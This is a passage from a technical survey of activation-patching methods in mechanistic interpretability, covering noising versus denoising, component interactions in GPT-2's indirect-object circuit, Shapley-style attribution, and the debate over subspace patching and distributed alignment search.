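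Gupta and colleagues suspect that smaller models overshoot and then correct for it. They converted the residual stream into logits after each layer. In the four smaller models, the correct name's lead peaked before the output and then fell, while in the two largest it was highest at the output. During training, the overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together. This fits the explanation, but they did not intervene on either one to test whether the other would change.

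## Effects that depend on the state of other components

A component's effect can depend on what the rest of the network is doing, as with backups and counterweights. Noising and denoising the same component then give different fractions, and the gap between them measures the dependence.

### The four runs

A component can take its clean or corrupted value, and so can the rest of the network, which makes four possible runs. "The rest" means the skip connection and the other heads in the same layer, which join the component's output in the residual stream. The model recomputes later layers in every run. Y(1, 0) is the score when the component is clean and the rest is corrupted, and the other three scores follow the same notation.

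| | Rest clean | Rest corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Component clean | Y(1, 1), the clean run | Y(1, 0), denoising |
| Component corrupted | Y(0, 1), noising | Y(0, 0), the corrupted run |

Subtracting the lower row from the upper one gives the component's effect in each setting. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the one that denoising measures the pure effect and the one that noising measures the natural effect:

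pure effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

natural effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

interaction = natural effect − pure effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 1) + Y(0, 0)

Judea Pearl introduced the term "natural indirect effect" in 2001 for the quantity that denoising measures. The total effect is the sum of the component's pure effect, the pure effect of the other components, and the interaction between them.

For example, suppose the score is

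Y = a + b − 0.8ab

where a and b are two components' values, each 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The score is 0 with both corrupted, 1 with either one clean, and 1.2 with both clean. Denoising a raises the score from 0 to 1, which is 83% of the total effect. Noising a lowers it from 1.2 to 1, which is 17%. The interaction is −0.8, because the two components together add 0.8 less than they would if each kept its separate effect.

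Both fractions are correct because they describe the same component under different conditions. Changing the conditions can even reverse an effect's direction. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite an epidemiological study of stomach infections in which drinking alcohol appeared to cause infection in younger people and prevent it in older ones.

### AND and OR structures

Heimersheim and Nanda use two kinds of logic gate to explain why noising and denoising can give different results. In an AND structure, the output requires both A and B, and in an OR structure, either one is enough. The table compares these structures with two components whose effects add.

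| Structure | Neither clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Both clean | Denoising A | Noising A | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| AND | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 100% | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0% | −1 |

The formula above is between the additive and OR rows. In general, a negative interaction makes the denoising fraction larger, and a positive one makes the noising fraction larger.

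Heimersheim and Nanda give a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompt consists of random words. The completion breaks if either word's embedding, the head or the neuron is noised. Denoising a single component restores the completion only if that component is the neuron, because its value from the clean prompt already reflects both words. A search that used only this kind of denoising would therefore find the neuron but miss the earlier steps of the circuit.

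The same two components can form either structure, depending on where their combined signal crosses a threshold. Suppose heads A and B each add 8 to the score that determines how much a later head attends to one word. If the other words' scores stay fixed, the attention weight on that word is a sigmoid function of its score relative to theirs. The sigmoid is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

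| Relative score without A or B | Weight with neither | Weight with one | Weight with both | Behaves like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8% | 98.2% | almost 100% | OR |
| −12 | almost 0% | 1.8% | 98.2% | AND |

In both rows, A and B add the same amounts to the score. The interaction comes from the later head's attention, so studying A and B alone wouldn't reveal it.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

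Flat regions cause another problem when researchers estimate patching effects instead of measuring them. Patching each component separately takes a lot of compute in a large model, so many researchers use attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a component's value by the gradient of the score. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) investigates when attribution patching misses important components.

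Saturated attention is one reason gradients can underestimate the effect of a patch. Suppose a word's relative attention score is 6 in the clean run, and patching a key would lower it to 0, reducing the attention weight from 99.8% to 50%. The sigmoid that converts the score to a weight is almost flat at 6, so the gradient there predicts a fall of only 1.5 percentage points. Kramár and colleagues fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for later steps, which adds less compute than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, on a prompt that asks for the country of a city, this correction recovered most of the attention components that the uncorrected estimate had missed.

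The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers. If a component adds 3 points directly and later layers subtract 2.7 in response, the true effect is 0.3. An estimate that overstates the response by 11% puts the effect at zero. To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass with one layer's contribution left out each time, then average the absolute values of the estimates. Two of the three neurons that this rescued most clearly had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as their total effects. (The third had no direct effect, so its cancellation must have been between indirect routes.)

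Noising and denoising can give the same result even when later layers cancel most of a component's effect. If the component adds 3 points and later layers always subtract 90% of that, both give 0.3 points. Agreement between them therefore rules out an interaction with the rest of the network, but not large opposing contributions.

Effects can also cancel across prompts. A component that adds 2 points on half of the prompts and subtracts 2 on the others has an average effect of zero. Kramár and colleagues measure this with a cancellation ratio. They divide the absolute value of the summed effects by the sum of their absolute values, then subtract the result from 1. The ratio is 1 in the example above and 0 when all effects have the same sign. They found frequent cancellation on the indirect object task, so they average the absolute values of effects. Interactions with opposite signs can likewise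 average to near zero.

### How large an interaction can be

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that an interaction depends on three things: how much the component's output changes between the two prompts (δ_M), how much the rest changes (δ_B), and how curved the later computation is. For a smooth network,

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score with respect to the residual stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. This follows from the definition. The interaction is the change in the component's effect when the rest changes, and a second derivative measures how a slope in one direction changes along another. In the formula Y = a + b − 0.8ab, the relevant second derivative is −0.8 and both changes are 1, which gives −0.8 again.

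The size of the interaction therefore has an upper limit:

|interaction| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ × ‖δ_B‖ × largest curvature in the region

The interaction is zero if either the component or the rest of the model doesn't change, or if their effects on the score add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved six heads' outputs from their clean to their corrupted values, and the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, as the formula suggests for a fixed change in the rest of the model.

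Similar prompts should then give similar results under noising and denoising. To test this, they ranked every attention head by each effect and computed the correlation between the two rankings. These are the values for GPT-2 small:

| Task | Difference between the prompts | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | one word is singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object | the names are exchanged | 0.919 |
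| Gender bias | one pronoun | 0.603 |
| Greater-than (complete a span of years) | the last two digits of the starting year | 0.513 |
| Indirect object | three unrelated names replace the original ones | 0.509 |

In larger models, the correlation fell to 0.15 for the indirect object task with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium and to 0.10 for the greater-than task in GPT-2 XL. The gender-bias result shows that prompts differing by one word can still produce sizeable interactions. The correlation gives every head equal weight, including the many that hardly affect the score, so a low value alone doesn't show that the most important heads change rank.

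Interactions are rare in transformers compiled with Tracr, which researchers use to test methods for finding circuits. Tracr turns a written program into transformer weights. It stores each variable in its own directions of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so most effects add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 compiled programs, and in 99 of them every interaction was below 0.00001. Even in the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where a patch changed the output. Finding the right circuit in these models is therefore little evidence that a method can handle interactions.

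### Interactions in the indirect object circuit

In GPT-2 small, the most important heads do change rank. Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of indirect object prompts in which the corrupted prompt replaces the names with three unrelated ones, so no name repeats. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads with those from the corrupted run lowered the clean score by 3.68 points. This is the total effect. The last word is the same in both prompts, and information about the names can reach its position only through attention, so replacing every head's output there reproduces the corrupted run's answer.

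| Head | Group | Pure effect | Interaction | Natural effect | Rank by pure effect | Rank by natural effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
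| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Head 9.9 produces 70% of the total effect under denoising and 8% under noising. The effect of head 9.6 changes sign. Its clean output helps the model on a corrupted prompt but hurts it on a clean one.

Copy suppression by head 10.7 is probably part of the explanation. In the clean run, this head lowers the logit of "Mary" when the Name Mover Heads copy it. Ablating head 10.7 raises the score by 1.25 points when the three Name Mover Heads are intact, but lowers it by 0.27 when all three have been removed. The prompt in the denoising run doesn't contain "Mary", so head 10.7 has no earlier "Mary" to attend to and should suppress head 9.9's output much less.

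The heads that detect the repeated name show the opposite pattern. Together with the S-Inhibition Heads, they produce a signal that steers the Name Mover Heads away from that name. On a corrupted prompt with three different names, this signal has little to act on, so denoising any of these heads alone has almost no effect. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads rank among the top 26 heads (the size of the known circuit) by natural effect, but only head 5.5 does by pure effect.

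A pure effect also depends on its surroundings, in this case a prompt without a repeated name, so denoising doesn't reveal a component's true effect, free of distortion by the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues use the interaction's sign and size as evidence of what a head does, and don't recommend removing it from patching results. The three patterns above largely match the groups that Wang and colleagues had identified independently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues warn that this worked because the circuit has distinct groups of heads, and that where a function is spread over many components, an interaction would mix several relationships and be hard to interpret.

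Choosing more similar prompts reduces the interactions but can hide parts of the circuit. If the corrupted prompt only swaps the two names, both prompts contain a repeated name, and the two rankings nearly agree. But none of the four Induction Heads is then in the top 26 under noising, although head 5.5 ranks second when the corrupted prompt uses unrelated names. The Name Mover Heads still depend on the signal that a name has repeated, but that signal is now the same in both prompts.

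### Interactions between groups of heads

When a researcher patches several components together, they can also interact with one another. For noising two components A and B,

cross-interaction = joint effect − effect of A alone − effect of B alone

The cross-interaction is also the amount by which either component's effect changes once the other is ablated. Its sign is opposite to the one in the AND/OR table because it compares noising effects. In an OR structure, ablating either component alone changes nothing, but ablating both removes the whole effect, so the cross-interaction is +1. In an AND structure, ablating either component already removes the whole effect, so the cross-interaction is −1.

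Cross-interactions can make a larger ablation less harmful than a smaller one. Replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the score by 3.68 points, but replacing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by 4.75, or 129% of the total effect. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs.

| Change in the score | Other 118 heads intact | Other 118 heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
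| Circuit intact | 0 | −1.44 |
| Circuit ablated | −4.75 | −3.68 |

The two separate losses sum to 6.19, so the cross-interaction is about −2.5. With the circuit intact, the other heads add 1.44 points to the right name's lead. Without it, they subtract about 1.1, pushing the model towards the wrong name. Ablating the circuit alone leaves this push in place, so the 129% is not evidence that these 26 heads contain more than the whole mechanism.

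Smaller groups show where the circuit's parts depend on each other. The four S-Inhibition Heads had negative cross-interactions with all nine heads that detect the repeated name, from −0.004 to −0.503. This is consistent with a chain, in which removing one part makes the others less useful. The S-Inhibition Heads had positive cross-interactions with both Negative Name Mover Heads, whose harm roughly halved when Vaidyanathan and colleagues ablated S-Inhibition Head 8.6. The S-Inhibition Heads help the model favour the right name, and the Negative Name Mover Heads then suppress it. The two groups therefore aren't substitutes for each other, although an OR structure would also give a positive sign.

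Vaidyanathan and colleagues also used cross-interactions to find an overlap between MLP layers that earlier work on the greater-than task had not described. The earlier work treated the first few MLP layers largely as a chain, which would make their cross-interactions negative. Ablating MLP layer 1 (counting from zero) lowered performance by 0.374 points and ablating layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but ablating both lowered it by 1.107. That is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects, and this positive cross-interaction suggests that layer 2 partly compensates for the loss of layer 1.

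The joint effect of three or more components is the sum of their separate effects, all pairwise interactions, all three-way interactions and so on. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million such terms. Gong and colleagues prove that a researcher can measure some sums of these terms without measuring each one. If she removes a set of components first, the change in another component's ablation effect equals the sum of all interactions between it and members of that set. For the three Name Mover Heads and one candidate backup, this sum has seven terms. When Gong and colleagues used only the three pairwise terms, they needed twice as many runs and identified the known backups slightly less well, with a score of 0.927 against 0.941 for the full sum.

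### Do the backups respond to the Name Mover Heads?

Gong and colleagues found that the eight known backup heads matter much more after the Name Mover Heads are removed, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the eight hardly interact with the Name Mover Heads.

| Backup head | Natural effect in the intact model | Change after ablating the Name Mover Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 11.2 | −0.36 | +0.60 |
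| 10.2 | +0.05 | +0.26 |
| 10.6 | +0.18 | +0.10 |
| 11.9 | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| 9.7 | +0.34 | +0.03 |
| 10.1 | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.10 | +0.11 | −0.02 |

Both studies found an increase across the group as a whole. The changes in the table average 0.13 points per head, while in Gong and colleagues' experiment the average effect of ablating one backup rose by less, from 0.046 to 0.102. They differ on which heads respond. More than half of the summed change in the table comes from head 11.2, which lowers the right name's lead in the intact model and raises it after the ablation.

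One likely reason is that Wang and colleagues chose heads for the list if their direct effect exceeded a threshold after the Name Mover Heads were removed, without requiring that the effect had grown. A head that had always copied the name a little could qualify. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 all attend to names and copy them much as the Name Mover Heads do, so they may be weak name movers that work in parallel. Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments support this for head 10.1, whose contribution did not measurably change with the Name Mover Heads' signal.

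The studies also use different measures. Gong and colleagues rank heads by their effect on the whole output distribution, and less than 1% of each backup head's effect on this measure lies along the difference between the two names' logits. A head can therefore rise in their ranking while hardly changing that difference.

Backups may also compensate for one another. In Gong and colleagues' data, ablating the Name Mover Heads increased the sum of the eight backups' individual effects by about 0.45 points, but increased the effect of ablating all eight together by 0.72. Ablating one backup at a time can miss this extra 0.27.

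Differences in method probably explain less. Gong and colleagues set outputs to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues inserted outputs from prompts with other names. If a Name Mover Head's output signals to later heads that the copying is done, as Rushing and Nanda suggest, inserting another copied name might keep the backups inactive. But Gong and colleagues' ranking identified the backups at least as well with average outputs (0.974) or outputs from other prompts (0.961) as with zeros. The ranking scored 0.93 and 0.92 on two other sentence templates. These checks tested the ranking, not each head's effect on the lead, so fully reconciling the results would require measuring that effect with both kinds of replacement on the same prompts.

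### Why a component has no unique share

When components interact, the share of an effect due to each one has no unique value. In the formula Y = a + b − 0.8ab, the noising fractions of a and b sum to 33%, and the denoising fractions sum to 167%. More data can't resolve this, since all four scores are already known exactly. The −0.8 term contributes only when both components are active, and the scores don't determine how to divide it between them. In an AND structure, where Y = ab, the entire effect requires both components, so dividing it between them is like dividing a rectangle's area between its width and height.

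Any division therefore needs a convention. The best known is the Shapley value, from game theory. A researcher starts with every component corrupted, switches them to clean one at a time, and records how much each adds. Each component's share is its average contribution over all possible orders. In the example, a adds 1 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes second, so its share is 0.6, or 50%.

For n components, the share of component i is

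φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum covers every set S of the other components, and v(S) is the score when only the components in S are clean. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. *Compositional RL* (2026), which uses the formula to divide credit among collaborating language models, lists four conditions that only this rule satisfies:

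- The shares sum to the total effect.
- Interchangeable components get equal shares.
- A component that never changes the outcome gets nothing.
- When two scores are added, the shares add too.

These conditions don't determine what counts as one component. Suppose any one of three heads is enough to produce the answer. Treated separately, each head gets a third of the credit. If a researcher groups two of them as a single component, the remaining head gets half, although the model hasn't changed.

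Other conventions give different shares. The Banzhaf value, for example, weights every set of other components equally (*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, 2026). Each of the three heads makes a difference only when both others are corrupted, which is one of four cases, so each gets 25% and the shares sum to 75%.

Exact Shapley values also require a run for every set of components, so they are feasible only when there are few components. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) divides a head's effect among its query, key and value, which takes eight runs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tested all 1,024 sets of ten heads on the indirect object task, for five samples of prompts, in about 21 minutes on one processor. It found strong pairwise interactions for heads whose patching scores were close to zero, including head 9.9. All 144 heads would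 form about 2 × 10⁴³ sets.

*A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) approximates each head's share of the effect by measuring single heads and pairs, giving each head half of every pairwise interaction it takes part in, and ignoring larger groups. Kramár and colleagues test a method that patches random sets of components and compares the average effect of sets with and without a given component. They show that if components interact only in pairs, the result differs from the effect of noising that component alone by p times the sum of its interactions, where p is the chance of including each component. They call this difference a bias, and it is one if the goal is to measure the effect of noising the component alone, but at p = ½ the quantity the method estimates is exactly the component's Banzhaf value.

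Averaging also hides information a researcher needs to act on the result. The additive, AND and OR structures all give A and B a Shapley share of 50%, but she could switch the behaviour off by ablating either component in the AND structure and would need to ablate both in the other two. Two heads in GPT-2 small show the same problem. If each head shares its interaction equally with the rest of the network, Name Mover Head 10.0 and S-Inhibition Head 8.6 both get 0.60 points. But denoising head 10.0 alone adds 0.82 points and noising it removes 0.38, while denoising head 8.6 alone adds nothing and noising it removes 1.21.

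## Subspaces that capture too little or too much

One component can also carry several kinds of information. The residual stream at one position of GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. At the last word of the Mary-and-John prompt, these numbers encode which name occurs twice and where, among other things. To test one variable at a time, researchers patch a subspace of the state and leave the rest unchanged. If the subspace misses part of the variable, the effect is smaller than the state's real contribution. But patching a subspace can also have an effect that patching the whole state does not.

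### Patching along one direction

A direction is a vector d of length 1. Patching along it produces

patched state = h + (d · Δ) d

where h is the state in the run that receives the patch, and Δ is the other run's state minus h. The dot product d · Δ measures how far apart the two states are along d. The patch closes that gap and changes nothing at right angles to d.

Let w be the gradient of the score with respect to the state, the direction to which the score responds most strongly. If the score changes linearly, then

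effect of patching along d = (d · Δ) × (d · w)

effect of the whole-state patch = Δ · w

A direction therefore has an effect only if the two runs differ along it and the later layers respond to it.

Suppose the activations in the two runs differ only along a direction u, and the later layers depend only on the component along u. If a researcher patches along a direction at an angle θ to u, the patch captures a fraction cos θ of the difference. Only a fraction cos θ of that change lies along u, so the patch produces cos²θ of the full effect.

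| Angle to the true direction | 0° | 20° | 30° | 45° | 60° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the effect | 100% | 88% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |

Patching along a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the correct one loses 19% of the effect. At 45°, it loses half. The missing half lies along the perpendicular direction in the same state, so patching the whole state at that location recovers the full effect. If some information bypasses that location instead, patching the whole state also recovers only part of the effect.

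### How distributed alignment search learns a direction

A single neuron is also a direction, and often a misaligned one. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a small network that answers "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

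The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, and a positive number means "true". The inputs (0, 1) give −1.20 and the inputs (1, 1) give +0.08. Patching h₁ from the second run into the first gives −0.26, which is 73% of the change, and the answer stays "false". Patching along (0.94, 0.34), only 20° away from h₁, transfers the first input completely. (The share isn't cos² 20°, or 88%, because the output reads the direction (1, 1), which is not the direction of the variable.)

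Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds such directions by gradient descent. The researcher first hypothesises an algorithm, picks one of its variables, and chooses a location in the network and a number of dimensions. Training then repeats four steps:

1. Rotate the states from two inputs with the same matrix, which starts out random.
2. Copy the chosen number of rotated dimensions from one state to the other.
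3. Rotate the result back and run the rest of the network.
4. Compare the output with the hypothesised algorithm's output after the same substitution, and adjust the rotation to reduce the mismatch.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS, which leaves the network's weights unchanged, on a network that receives two pairs of objects and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. In the first layer, which has 16 neurons, interchange accuracy rose from 88% with one dimension per variable to 97% with two and 100% with eight. Their best alignment with groups of single neurons reached 73%. In the second layer, no width got above 57%, and guessing gives 50%. Widening a subspace therefore helps only if the layer's state still holds the variable in a form that a rotation can separate.

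Even a score of 100% doesn't show that the subspace holds only the intended variable. In one study of a BERT model, a subspace behaved exactly like the variable "the first word implies the second", as "taxi" implies "car". A second rotation, inside that subspace, then isolated the identity of the first word with 97–98% accuracy, so the subspace held a record of the two words rather than a single yes or no.

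### Variables that one direction cannot hold

A variable may need several directions because it has several values. For example, a model might encode and read the variable along one direction for one kind of prompt pair and along a perpendicular direction for a second kind. Intervening along a direction between them, at an angle φ to the first, produces cos²φ of the full effect on the first kind of pair and sin²φ on the second. If both kinds are equally common, the average is 50% at every angle.

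Tanyel and Ayvaz found a real example in the indirect object task with twenty names, where different prompt pairs contrast different names. In the last state before the output, no single direction reached the total effect in any of their models, but learned subspaces of 16 or more dimensions exceeded it in all of them.

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, compares DAS with simpler ways to choose a subspace. One hypothesis it tests is that a model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one. If so, replacing the carry in 17 + 25 with the carry from 30 + 47, which is zero, should change the answer from 42 to 32. Another hypothesis is that a model answers multiple-choice questions by finding the position of the right option and then looking up its letter. The table gives interchange accuracy at the best layer, on questions the model answers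 correctly without a patch.

| Method | Option position, Gemma-2 2B | Option position, Llama-3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 88% | 84% | 35% | 65% |
| Selected principal components | 81% | 83% | 44% | 56% |
| Selected neurons | 80% | 82% | 43% | 58% |

The scores for the carry may be low because the models do not carry the one at all, spread the carry over several token positions, or encode it in a way that no linear subspace captures. In Gemma, DAS also failed to find the best linear subspace. Selected neurons and selected principal components span linear subspaces too, and both scored higher than DAS's 35%.

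The multiple-choice task shows why patching the whole state can't always replace patching a subspace. Mueller and colleagues change both the position of the right option and the option letters between prompts. If the patch transfers only the position, the model should give the letter at that position in its own prompt. A whole-state patch often transfers the other prompt's letter too, so it does poorly in most layers.

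A nonlinear code can also produce a misleading 50% recovery. Suppose two neurons each take the value +1 or −1, and the variable is whether they agree. Later layers use the product of the two values, which is +1 for "same" and −1 for "different", and all four combinations are equally common. Patching the second neuron from a "different" run into a "same" run changes the product on half of the pairs, so the average goes from +1 to 0, which is a recovery of 50%. Patching any other single direction also gives exactly 50% on average. But patching the second neuron from another "same" run lowers the average to 0 too, so the patch scrambles the variable without transferring it.

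### Maps that can fit any algorithm

To capture nonlinear codes, a researcher could replace the rotation in DAS with a more flexible alignment map, the function that translates a state into the algorithm's variables and back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) shows that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if this map is unrestricted. After the intervention exchanges the variable's value, such a map can translate the result back into whichever state makes the network give the predicted answer. The map itself then performs the task, so almost any network appears to implement almost any algorithm. With nonlinear maps, interchange accuracy exceeded 80% even in randomly initialised models.

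A linear map may miss a real variable, while a flexible map may appear to find one that isn't there. One result shows that the map needed for perfect accuracy becomes simpler as a model trains. The simplicity of this map is therefore better evidence that a variable is real than accuracy alone, though it only partly resolves the problem.

A linear map can also mislead. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks for the task with two pairs of objects. It failed in small networks, but its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input.

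### An effect from a disconnected and a dormant direction

Makelov and colleagues show with three neurons how a linear patch can create an effect. Their network copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The first neuron varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so its direction is called disconnected. The second could change the output but is always 0, so its direction is called dormant. Only the third carries the signal from the input to the output.

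A run with x = 1 has the state (1, 0, 1), and a run with x = 5 has the state (5, 0, 5). Patching h₃ from the second run into the first changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Patching along the diagonal between h₁ and h₂, the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, gives the state (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This patch has the full effect even though h₃ never changes. The difference between the runs comes from the disconnected neuron h₁, and the patch writes half of it into the dormant neuron h₂, giving h₂ a value of 2 that no input produces.

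Makelov and colleagues looked for this in a language model by using DAS on GPT-2 small to find a single direction for the order of the two names. They searched MLP layer 8 at the last word. This layer lies between the S-Inhibition Heads and the Name Mover Heads and seems to play no significant part in the circuit. Its 3,072 neurons feed into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its internal state don't affect anything later. They also ran the same search on the residual stream after layer 8. The table gives the fall in the logit difference on their scale, where 100% means the names are tied.

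| Patch | Inside MLP layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect disappears with the disconnected part, and patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. In the residual stream, the three patches have similar effects. (There, "disconnected" means the part that the Name Mover Heads' queries can't read, since no part of the stream is invisible to all later components.)

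Overfitting doesn't explain the result, because the test prompts had new names, objects and templates. Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The neurons' activations will differ between the two kinds of prompt, partly along directions with no effect, and some other direction will be able to write the signal that the later component reads. This doesn't require the layer to have learned any role. They found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

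Makelov and colleagues connect this to model editing, which changes a stored fact by changing the weights of one MLP layer. Earlier work had found that edits succeed even in layers that don't seem to store the fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated a standard kind of edit with an intervention along one direction, and removing the disconnected part of that direction eliminated almost all of the intervention's effect. An edit can therefore work through a dormant direction, so its success doesn't show where the model stores the fact.

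### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first apply the test to h₃, the neuron that carries the signal in the small network. Increasing h₃ by 2 changes the output by the same amount as increasing h₂ by 1, so even the direction of h₃ has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8). Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with that vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the effect, so the test would reject the correct direction.

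This 20% comes from the length of the remaining vector. Rescaling the vector to length 1, as patching along a direction requires, restores the full effect. The vector appears twice in the patch formula and its squared length is 0.2, so rescaling multiplies the effect by five. (Wu and colleagues write instead that rescaling would increase the loss.) The test still fails in this network because the output depends on only one direction. Removing the disconnected part of any direction leaves either nothing or that one, so the diagonal between h₁ and h₂ also passes. In GPT-2's MLP layer, the outputs depend on up to 768 dimensions, so the test can distinguish between directions.

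Wu and colleagues also doubt that the direction in the MLP layer has much effect. It changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with about 70% for a direction in the residual stream, and they take this as a failure to find any relevant structure. But their own results show that low accuracy is weak evidence that such structure is absent. No single head in layer 8 scored above 0%, not even S-Inhibition Heads 8.6 and 8.10, and those two together scored below 20%. Each of the two can carry part of the signal even if intervening on it alone never changes the answer.

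One objection to the graded measure is that it can be large when nothing important changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference halves. This is a fair concern for prompts near a tie, but GPT-2 small starts with an average logit difference of about 3.5, so a 46.7% decrease is roughly 1.6 logits.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a separate experiment on factual recall. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained one direction for each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. One direction, for example, was trained to make GPT-2 XL place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction may just return the answer it was trained to give.

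Both sides accept that the patch changes the output and that patching the whole MLP layer does not, but they disagree about what this means. Wu and colleagues would regard a well-supported case as evidence of "latent causal structure", since a network's states will nearly always vary along some directions that later layers ignore. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two subspaces whose effects normally cancel out, and that the patch separates them. But they consider this unlikely because it would require almost exact cancellation in layer after layer. The experiment with random weights supports their view, because training can't have put a name-order signal into weights it never changed. It shows that such directions can arise without a learned role, but not that all of them do.

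### Why a part can exceed the whole

The residual-stream direction, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful to the model's computation, also had a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% against 123.6%). Published results often contain such excesses. On CausalGym, a benchmark of 29 linguistic tasks, the median ratio of DAS's score to the whole-state patch's score is between two and three. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz investigate whether the network or the training method produces the excess.

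They begin by proving that, to first order (as long as the score responds linearly), the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole state. For any complete set of perpendicular directions d₁, d₂, …,

Σ (dᵢ · Δ)(dᵢ · w) = Δ · w

A part's effect therefore exceeds the whole effect exactly when the effects of the remaining parts add up to a negative number. In the three-neuron network, changing x from 1 to 5 should add 4 to the output. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds 4, patching along (1, −1, 0)/√2 subtracts 4, and patching h₃ adds 4. A whole-state patch includes all three, so the first two effects cancel and the total is 4.

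The largest effect of a single direction depends on the angle θ between the change in the state and the direction that the score reads:

largest effect / whole-state effect = ½ (1 + 1/cos θ)

| Angle between the change and the reader | 0° | 45° | 60° | 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect of one direction | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.50 | 3.38 |

When the angle between the change and the reader is 0°, no direction gives more than the whole-state effect, and misaligned directions give less, following the cos²θ rule. At larger angles, patching along either the change or the reader gives the whole-state effect, while every direction between them gives more, with the maximum halfway. For example, if the change is (1, 0) and the reader is (1, 1), the whole-state effect is 1. Patching along the bisector gives 1.21, because it also moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, which the input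 doesn't change. If the reader is (0, 1), the whole-state effect is zero, but patching along the bisector still gives 0.5, because the bisector again combines a disconnected direction with a dormant one.

### How the training objective selects such parts

DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the target answer becomes more probable, so it rewards a patch for moving the output further than patching the whole state would. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS on up to 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began with the state after the last layer at the final word, a complete cut, where patching the whole state has exactly the total effect.

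On the movie reviews that Qwen2.5-0.5B judges "great" or "terrible", the direction that DAS learned moved the answer by 3.0 times the total effect. Before any training, the angle formula had predicted a maximum of 3.1. Across all tasks and models, DAS exceeded the total effect in 1,103 of 1,168 cases, and its median effect ranged from 1.64 to 3.00 times the total effect, depending on the model. In tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was about 80°, which allows effects well above the total effect.

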